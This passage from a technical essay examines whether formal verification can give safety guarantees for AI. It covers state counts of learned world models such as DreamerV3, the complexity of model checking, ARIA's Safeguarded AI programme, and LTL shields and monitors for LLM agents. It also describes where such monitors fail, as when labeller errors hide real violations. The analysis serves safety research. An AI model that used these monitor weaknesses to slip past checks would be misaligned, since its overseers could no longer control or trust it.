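They discuss scaling only qualitatively. A more abstract state space can make verification easier but may make the predictions less accurate. For models based on physics, they expect "immense computational complexity" and suggest building large models from approximate modules, as science treats fluids as made of molecules and molecules as made of atoms. For people, whom no model predicts both accurately and intelligibly, they suggest allowing a set of behaviours and requiring the specification to hold for each. Combining such a set with probabilities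 gives a Markov decision process, and model checking it can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

### Counting the states of DreamerV3

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents DreamerV3, an agent that learns a world model from experience and trains its behaviour on sequences the model predicts. It was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human data or a prepared curriculum. Its world model is a trained simulator and so belongs to Level 1.

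The model's state consists of a list of categorical variables, each with a fixed number of possible values, and a list of recurrent numbers that serve as the model's memory. Given a state and an action, a neural network computes the new recurrent numbers, then uses them to compute a probability for every value of every categorical variable. The model draws the variables' new values at random according to these probabilities. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) describes an earlier version, which introduced the categorical variables in place of normally distributed real numbers.

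*Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) uses an implementation of DreamerV3 whose categorical part has 1,024 entries, which corresponds to 32 variables with 32 values each. This part alone has 32^32 = 2^160, or about 1.5 × 10^48, possible values. The implementation also has 512 recurrent numbers. Hafner and colleagues' default version has 8,192 recurrent numbers and 64 values per categorical variable.

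The next table assumes that each number takes 32 bits and that the default version also has 32 categorical variables. TD-MPC2 and LeWM are other learned world models from the 2026 study.

| World model | Categorical part | Other numbers | State bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | none | 192 | 6,144 |
| TD-MPC2 | none | 512 | 16,384 |
| DreamerV3, smaller version | 160 bits | 512 | 16,544 |
| DreamerV3, default version | 192 bits | 8,192 | 262,336 |

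The last row allows about 10^78,971 states. A four-state automaton multiplies any of these figures by at most four, which adds two bits.

The figures are upper bounds, because many combinations of recurrent numbers may never occur. The categorical part, however, reaches its bound. To keep training stable, Hafner and colleagues mix 1% of a uniform distribution into every probability the network computes, so each of the 32 values always has a probability of at least 1/3,200. Every one of the 2^160 combinations can therefore follow any state, and the smaller version has at least 2^160 reachable states and 2^320 moves. Visiting 2^160 states at a million per second would take about 5 × 10^34 years.

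This mixture also makes an ordinary LTL check useless. If the propositions depend only on the categorical part, they can take any sequence of values after the first state, as in the two-state system from the PSPACE-hardness proof. G ¬p then fails if even one combination makes p true, although that combination may have a probability of around 10^-112 per step. Only a probabilistic check gives a meaningful answer, and the probabilistic tools described in the previous section handle a few million states, or a few billion with disk storage.

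A system with a large number of states can still have a proof. The lock with 154 processes also has more than 2^160 states, yet an invariant with 11,935 conditions proves mutual exclusion. That invariant is easy to find because every process follows the same three-state pattern and an engineer knows what the lock variable is for. The recurrent numbers in DreamerV3, however, come from training, and nobody knows in advance which of them matter for a given requirement.

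### A network as a short description

A recurrent network that stores its numbers with finite precision is a finite system, and its weights are a short description of it. The default DreamerV3 has about 200 million parameters, which take 800 megabytes at 32 bits each. Checking a fixed formula on such a network is PSPACE-complete in the size of the network, as it is for parallel components.

The upper bound follows from the guessing algorithm used for explicit graphs, because it can find successors by running the network. For the smaller DreamerV3, the algorithm needs about 8 kilobytes beyond the memory needed to run the network.

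For the lower bound, a network of ReLU units, which compute max(0, x), can simulate a Turing machine that uses at most P tape cells. As before, the content of a cell includes the machine's internal state if the head is on that cell.

1. For each cell i and each possible content a, there is one recurrent unit x(i, a). It is 1 if cell i contains a and 0 otherwise.
2. For each cell i and all contents a, b and c, a hidden unit computes max(0, x(i−1, a) + x(i, b) + x(i+1, c) − 2). It is 1 if the three neighbouring cells contain a, b and c, and 0 otherwise.
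3. The new value of x(i, d) is the sum of the hidden units for cell i whose three contents the machine's rules turn into d.

Exactly one hidden unit per cell is 1, so the sum is always 0 or 1, and a few bits per number are enough. The two end cells have only one neighbour, so they need pairs instead of triples. A ten-cell machine with nine possible contents per cell needs 90 recurrent units and 5,994 hidden ones, and the number of units grows only in proportion to the length of the tape. As in the proof for parallel components, the network satisfies G ¬accept exactly when the machine never accepts.

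The upper bound requires finite precision. Siegelmann and Sontag showed in the 1990s that recurrent networks with exact rational numbers can simulate every Turing machine, so no algorithm can decide such questions for all of these networks.

The construction sets every weight by hand, and the hardness result concerns the worst case. Trained networks may be easier cases, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that.

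### Checking a single step

An inductive invariant or a ranking function avoids the state graph, but the verifier still has to show that no single move breaks its conditions. If the world model is a ReLU network, this means determining whether any input in a given range makes the network produce a forbidden output. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete.

A reduction from 3SAT shows why it is hard. The network receives one number xi between 0 and 1 for each variable and adds up two kinds of terms:

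- For each variable, xi − max(0, 2xi − 1). This equals xi up to 1/2 and 1 − xi above it, so it is 0 only if xi is exactly 0 or 1.
- For each clause, max(0, 1 − u − v − w), where u, v and w stand for its three literals. A literal is xi, or 1 − xi if the variable is negated. Once all variables are 0 or 1, this term is 0 only if at least one literal is 1.

No term can be negative, so the network outputs 0 for some input exactly when the 3SAT instance has a solution. The problem is also in NP, because a short certificate can list which ReLU units are active. Once these are fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming finds a suitable input in polynomial time.

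Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, handled aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units, and later tools handle far larger networks. But those tools often check whether small changes to one input can change the output. Most units stay either active or inactive across such small changes, so the solver has few cases to distinguish. A certificate for a world model has to cover every state that satisfies the invariant, so many more units can switch between active and inactive.

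Dalrymple and colleagues suggest shortening the time the guarantee has to cover. An AI system could run for a limited period and then shut down or switch to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. For a horizon of k steps, a tool can connect k copies of the network, as in bounded model checking. Deciding whether a violation exists is then in NP if k is at most polynomial in the size of the network.

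Bounding the probability of a violation is harder. DreamerV3 looks 15 steps ahead in training, and over 15 steps the categorical part of the smaller version can take 2^2400 different sequences of values. Simulation avoids this problem because its accuracy doesn't depend on the number of states. If three million independent runs produce no violation, the probability of a violation per run is below about one in a million, with 95% confidence. But each run follows one policy and one model of human behaviour, so if the world model allows a set of behaviours, the runs provide no bound for the ones that nobody simulated.

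Verifiers also have a scale, from no guarantee at Level 0 to a human-readable proof at Level 10. Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees require at least Level 8, where a formula gives the share of the state space that the tests have covered so far. A tool that tested a million states per second for a year would cover about 2 × 10^-35 of the categorical combinations of the smaller DreamerV3. Level 9 requires a sound bound on the probability of failure, which may come from a proof and does not depend on visiting states.

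### Abstract and modular models

People who check AI agents against LTL formulas can use much smaller models. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes transition systems whose states record the task, the agent's memory and its earlier tool calls. The propositions are facts such as "authenticated" or "budget exceeded". Three such facts and ten stages of a task give at most 80 states. If each state also recorded the last ten tool calls, with 20 tools available, there would be about 10^13 possible histories, so the check is easy only if someone has worked out which facts summarise the history.

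*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) applies LTL to neural networks that keep a hidden state from step to step. Its propositions are linear inequalities over the environment's state, and a requirement must hold on every path from a given set of starting points. The method allows several agents that observe only part of the environment. The networks are the agents, not a learned model of the environment. The states are vectors of real numbers, so there is no finite graph of states to count.

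*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes learning a predictive model together with a symbolic abstraction of it, and verifying the abstraction. It cites earlier work in which researchers could measure the error of such an abstraction. If the abstraction has 1,000 states, its product with a four-state automaton has at most 4,000 nodes, however many numbers the learned model's recurrent state contains. The guarantee depends on the size of the abstraction's error.

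According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if a world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that satisfies the specification in the model for n steps does so in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 0.001, this bound is 98.5% after 15 steps and 37% after 1,000. After 36,000 steps, the length of the longest Minecraft episode in Hafner and colleagues' tests, it is about 2 × 10^-16. For a requirement like G ¬p, which concerns infinite paths, the bound is zero for every positive ε.

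Models written by hand can also have enormous numbers of states. A supply chain model that tracks the stock of 50 warehouses, each with 0 to 99 pallets, has 10^100 states. Its advantage over a neural network is that an engineer can see which parts of the model influence each other.

Compositional verification uses this structure. A tool checks each component separately against a contract that states what the component may assume about the others and what it must guarantee. Ten components with 1,000 states each can have 10^30 states together. If the automaton for each contract has 20 states, ten separate checks visit at most 200,000 product nodes in total. The assumptions in a contract enlarge its automaton, so part of the system's size moves into the formulas. Someone also has to find the contracts, and many AI components have no formal specification. Dalrymple and colleagues point to methods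 that infer contracts automatically.

### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The Advanced Research + Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, runs a programme based on these ideas. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has a budget of £59 million. David Dalrymple was its first director. Its original aim, set out in a 2024 thesis, was to show that frontier AI could work in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

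ARIA has since changed the plan twice. In November 2025 it stopped an £18 million phase for developing specialised AI systems shortly before applications closed. ARIA (2025) explained in an interview that many of the capabilities this phase would have developed now seemed likely to arrive anyway. It later dropped a planned call for applications in physical domains and moved its focus to cybersecurity, where eight projects with £22 million in funding are testing whether AI can help prove production software and hardware secure.

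In the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the new director, Nora Ammann, attributes the changes to faster AI progress than expected and worse prospects for an international agreement on gatekeepers. She does not cite a failure of verification, so the changes are weak evidence about whether large world models can be verified. After the changes, the programme concentrates on systems whose exact description exists as code. Energy grids, supply chains and clinical trials remain possible later applications, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

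Ammann acknowledges that proof-writing effort has historically scaled poorly with system size, and expects AI tools to change this. She considers the state spaces of physical systems with neural controllers "too large" for techniques designed around discrete, hand-written programs, and proposes neural certificates instead. The programme also aims to model systems with infinitely many states, which rules out explicit search.

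### The dispute over feasibility

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules that a prover could start from. Even with such rules, he thinks, nobody could measure the initial conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk at a FAR.AI event, makes a similar point about biology, comparing what some proposals require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The speaker welcomes formally verified software but does not regard it as a substitute for work on AI safety.

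These objections concern accuracy, but accuracy affects the number of states because making a model more faithful usually means adding variables.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee is weaker where the model is less reliable. This is sound, but a more cautious model allows more behaviours, and as with any abstraction, one of them may be a false counterexample that blocks the proof.

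They also argue that an AI system can be dangerous only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. But DreamerV3 learns good behaviour from a model with at least 2^160 states by sampling short sequences, without examining the other states. A model good enough for planning may therefore still be far too large to verify.

Their remaining reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but doing so does not reduce the work of checking them.

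In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a proponent answers that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be formally verified. This is compatible with the hardness results, because a designer needs only one system with a short proof. The approach is most convincing where the designer controls everything the requirement mentions. Dalrymple and colleagues' near-term examples include computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and DNA synthesizers that cannot make certain pathogens. If the requirement is a fixed list of forbidden DNA sequences, the synthesizer only has to compare strings, so a model of its software is enough. If the requirement is that the synthesizer makes no harmful sequence, the world model also has to predict which sequences are harmful, and the critics' objection about biology applies in full.

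## What a short safety specification leaves uncounted

In LTL, the requirement that a DNA synthesizer never makes a harmful sequence is G ¬harm. This formula has size 3, and its negation, F harm, has a two-state automaton. The formula is just as short for a chatbot or a power grid, because its length does not depend on how hard it is to tell whether a state is harmful.

### A missing premise

Applied to safety specifications, the argument from short formulas runs as follows:

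1. Checking a formula takes time linear in the system and at most exponential in the formula.
2. Safety specifications are short, and many have the form G ¬harm.
3. So the specification adds almost nothing to the cost.

The theorem behind the first step concerns transition systems whose states are already labeled with the propositions that hold in them. The conclusion therefore also assumes that finding these labels takes little computation. This is true of the lock, where c1 is one bit of the state, but to decide whether a state is harmful, a tool may have to run a large classifier or simulate what happens next.

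In the earlier example of a system with 100 million states, the search with a two-state automaton takes at most about three minutes. If a classifier needs 10 milliseconds for each state, labelling them all takes a million seconds, or more than eleven days.

One reply is that labelling is part of building the model, not checking it. The tool labels each state once, however large the automaton is. The complexity results also still hold if a program can compute a label in time polynomial in the size of the state's description, because the PSPACE algorithm can run that program whenever it needs a label. This reply is correct for a search that visits states one by one. The labels of different states do not depend on each other, so a thousand machines could finish the eleven days of work in about 17 minutes.

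The reply fails for methods that avoid listing the states. Take a system with b Boolean variables that may start in any of its 2^b states and then stays there. Let "harm" hold in a state when the variables satisfy a given list of 3SAT clauses. The system satisfies G ¬harm exactly when the clauses have no solution, so the problem is coNP-complete even though the formula has size 3 and the system never changes state. A proof by induction has the same difficulty, because the solver has to show that the invariant excludes every harmful state. If a neural network defines harm, the solver has to reason about the whole network.

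Proposals for guaranteed safe AI often put the definition of harm in the world model. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) reduces the specification to a single yes-or-no variable, "harm", whose probability depends on the learned model of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues note that how detailed a world model must be depends on the specification. A formula of size 3 can therefore require a much larger system.

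### One rule written three ways

Consider the rule that an AI agent may take at most k actions without approval. Suppose that every step is either an action or an approval, and let p mean "approval". The rule then says that any k + 1 consecutive steps include an approval:

G(p ∨ X(p ∨ X(p ∨ … ∨ X p)))

With k copies of X, this formula has size 3k + 2. An engineer can also skip the formula and write the automaton for violations by hand. It counts the actions since the last approval and moves to an accepting state when the count reaches k + 1. The third option is to add the counter to the system and require only that it never exceeds the limit. For k = 10, the sizes are:

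| Version | Formula size | Automaton states | Growth of the system | Limit on product nodes per original state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X operators | 32 | 12 | none | 12 |
| Counter automaton | no formula | 12 | none | 12 |
| Counter variable | 3 | 2 | up to 12 times | 24 |

An automaton for violations needs at least 12 states. An accepting run on a path with eleven actions followed only by approvals cannot repeat a state during the first eleven steps. If it did, we could cut out the loop, and the automaton would accept a path that obeys the rule.

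The X version breaks down if the agent can also pause, because X counts steps rather than actions. With a for "action", a violation is then

F(a ∧ X(¬p U (a ∧ X(¬p U …))))

For k = 10, this formula has size 62 and height 21, while the automaton still has 12 states and the counter variable is unchanged. For k = 1,000 and no pauses, the formula with X has size 3,002 and the automaton has 1,002 states, but the counter takes only ten bits.

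Putting counters into the system can multiply its number of states when there are several rules. If ten agents each have a limit of ten actions, ten separate checks each use a 12-state automaton. Ten counters in the system can take 12^10, or about 62 billion, combinations of values, unless the tool drops the counters that the current formula does not mention.

We can move any LTL formula φ into the system in this way. The product of a system and the automaton for ¬φ is a transition system, once each dead end leads to a non-accepting state that repeats forever. If "acc" marks the accepting nodes, the original system satisfies φ exactly when the product satisfies ¬G F acc, which has size 4 however long φ is. The length of a specification therefore means little unless we also know what the model stores and how it computes its labels.

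### Temporal rules for AI agents

Many AI agents are language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. Researchers have begun to write rules for these calls in temporal logic. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, describe a shield, a program that checks each proposed call and blocks those that would break a rule. A language model first translates a manual written for people into LTL. Their example is a manual for booking business trips:

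| Rule for one route | Formula | Size |
|---|---|---|
| No booking before a distance check | ¬(train ∨ flight) W checked | 6 |
| No flight after a check finds less than 500 km | G(short → G ¬flight) | 6 |
| A booking eventually succeeds | F(train_ok ∨ flight_ok) | 4 |

These formulas are about as long as the common patterns in the 1999 survey. The manual also forbids business class unless there is an urgent reason and no economy seat, but this rule is written as a constraint on the arguments of the booking call, not in LTL. The specification language also has a function that counts earlier events, so a limit on the number of actions could go into a proposition instead of the temporal formula. The shield tracks each route separately, so ten cities would give 90 one-way routes and 270 formulas.

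*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule for a shop's customer service agent, which must identify the customer by email before it looks up an order. The rule attaches three conditions: the lookup succeeded, the order exists, and it belongs to this customer. In LTL this is a single weak until of size 8, but two of its propositions require a query to the shop's database. With such rules enforced while the model writes its calls, compliance rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The guarantee covers the rules as written, so it depends on how accurately they translate the shop's policy.

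Other tools check an agent's plan before it runs. Nikolaou (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, turns the plan into a transition system whose labels record the tool calls and where each piece of data came from. The model checker nuXmv tests this system against policies in CTL, and a counterexample helps the agent repair the plan. *Agentproof* (2026) automatically extracts an agent's workflow graph and checks safety rules in time linear in the graph's size. Such labels come directly from the plan or workflow, so the premise that labels take little computation to obtain holds. But a label that records which tool ran does not show whether the result was harmful. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* warns that model checking of language models' plans becomes intractable as the plans get longer and the number of propositions grows.

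### Who decides what is true

Many rules for agents use propositions that no simple program can evaluate. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, mention a requirement to greet customers warmly and give an identification number before continuing a conversation. One weak until operator can express the ordering, but a person or a language model has to judge whether the greeting was warm.

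The monitor's verdicts are provably correct if the labels are perfect, but the six language models tested as labelers made errors. Their accuracy was 98% to 99% in a simulated science laboratory but only 77% to 79% in a logistics task, where the largest models did no better than a small one. Even high accuracy may not be enough for long runs. If each label is independently correct with probability 98%, the probability that 100 labels are all correct is 13%. A single false report of harm makes the monitor report a violation of G ¬harm, and a single missed harm can hide a real violation. One version of the monitor therefore restarts after each violation, so that it can measure how often a rule is violated.

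Still, small models that only labelled events for an exact LTL monitor detected violations better than the largest models did when judging whole logs. In a separate test, small models checking a simple ordering rule without a monitor started to fail when the two events were about ten steps apart.

Anand and colleagues tested the same rules with different labellers. In one domain, an agent based on the model Gemma 4 had an estimated 79% probability of completing a task correctly in three runs out of three when GPT-4.1 supplied the labels. With Llama 3.1 as the labeller, this fell to 5%. In a retail domain, the choice of labeller made little difference (31% and 28%). Labelling with GPT-4.1 cost at most 1.2 US cents per test case, which is cheap for a single run, but a model checker needs labels for every state it visits. At a hundredth of a cent per state, labelling 100 million states would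 cost $10,000.

Other systems use a model to decide difficult propositions or leave them out. *Sapien* (2026) has "semantic predicates", conditions in ordinary English that a language model decides. *VIGIL* (2026) instructs the model that translates policies to mark a rule as unsupported if it cannot connect the rule to the available actions and data. The resulting formulas then cover only part of the policy.

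Labels that match a log may still be wrong about the world. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) separates the proposition that a returned record showed a contract had ended from the proposition that the contract has ended. A monitor that reads only the log can check the first, but checking the second requires access to the world or a model of it.

### Translating English into LTL

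Language models now write many of these formulas. *ShieldAgent* (2025), for example, uses GPT-4o to extract policies from long documents and write each as an LTL rule. The measured accuracy of such translations depends heavily on the test.

Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, generated 1,475 formulas with up to 80 operators and propositions and described each in English. Given only an instruction, Claude Opus 4.7 produced an equivalent formula in 67.7% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 62.8%. Accuracy fell as the formulas became longer, more deeply nested or required larger automata. The formulas are random, so they are probably harder than most real requirements. Some of the English was also faulty, and the average success rate was 9.3 percentage points higher after people corrected 29.3% of the machine-written paraphrases.

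On the requirements that Newcomb and Ochoa took from real documents, six models had a similar average first-try success rate of about 75%, but the rate for individual requirements ranged from 17% to 100%.

*Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English and Walker, 2025) finds that existing systems translate the logical structure reliably but struggle to connect the propositions to a concrete set of states. In a test that includes such a set of states, the system in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) wrote a well-formed formula in 93.7% of cases and one with the intended meaning in 27.8%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, reached 15.4% with five examples in its prompt.

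A wrong formula can be as short and as quick to check as the right one, and the model checker cannot detect the mistake. Bayat and colleagues therefore translate each formula back into English with fixed rules and ask the user to confirm it.

### When the formula becomes the bottleneck

Many requirements for agents hold only if users and tools cooperate. An agent cannot book a trip if the booking tool always fails. The shield of Anand and colleagues deals with this by giving up. In one benchmark, it lets the agent finish after 25 calls even if it has not done everything the manual requires. A proof instead needs an explicit assumption, for instance that every call to tool i eventually returns:

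G(call_i → F return_i)

With ten such assumptions, a response property grows from size 5 to size 65. As the earlier argument about conjunctions suggests, the assumptions also multiply the number of states in the automaton. The automaton for the negated property must track which calls are still open. If the propositions are independent, any of the 2^10 sets of calls may be open, so the automaton needs at least 1,024 states. With twenty tools, it needs more than a million.

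An engineer can avoid this by adding a proposition open_i that is true while a call to tool i is open. The assumption becomes G F ¬open_i, an ordinary fairness condition, and for ten tools the automaton needs about a dozen states. Again, the system must record the information instead of the automaton, though it may already do so. If the agent makes only one call at a time, few of the 1,024 states can occur in the product even without the new proposition.

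Without such a change, the assumptions can easily need more bits than a small model. The 80 states of the abstract agent model from the previous section fit in seven bits, while ten assumptions about tools add at least ten bits.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, points out that Boolean temporal logic cannot directly express a limit on the rate of false alarms in a rolling window. A finite encoding is possible, but its size depends on the kind of check. For the rule "at most ten false alarms in any 100 consecutive steps", an ordinary search for a violation takes 902 automaton states, because it can guess which alarm is the first of eleven and then count steps and alarms. A deterministic automaton has to track when the recent alarms occurred, which takes one state for each way to choose 10 items out of 100, about 1.7 × 10^13, plus one for violations.

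A monitor that only watches a run can store the current state of that automaton in 44 bits and ignore its other states. Those states do matter to a tool that builds the whole product to compute probabilities. They also matter to a tool that computes a shield in advance by solving a game between the agent and its environment, as Anand and colleagues do, if it has to build the whole game. For such tools, this one-sentence rule could add nearly as many states as a lock with forty processes.
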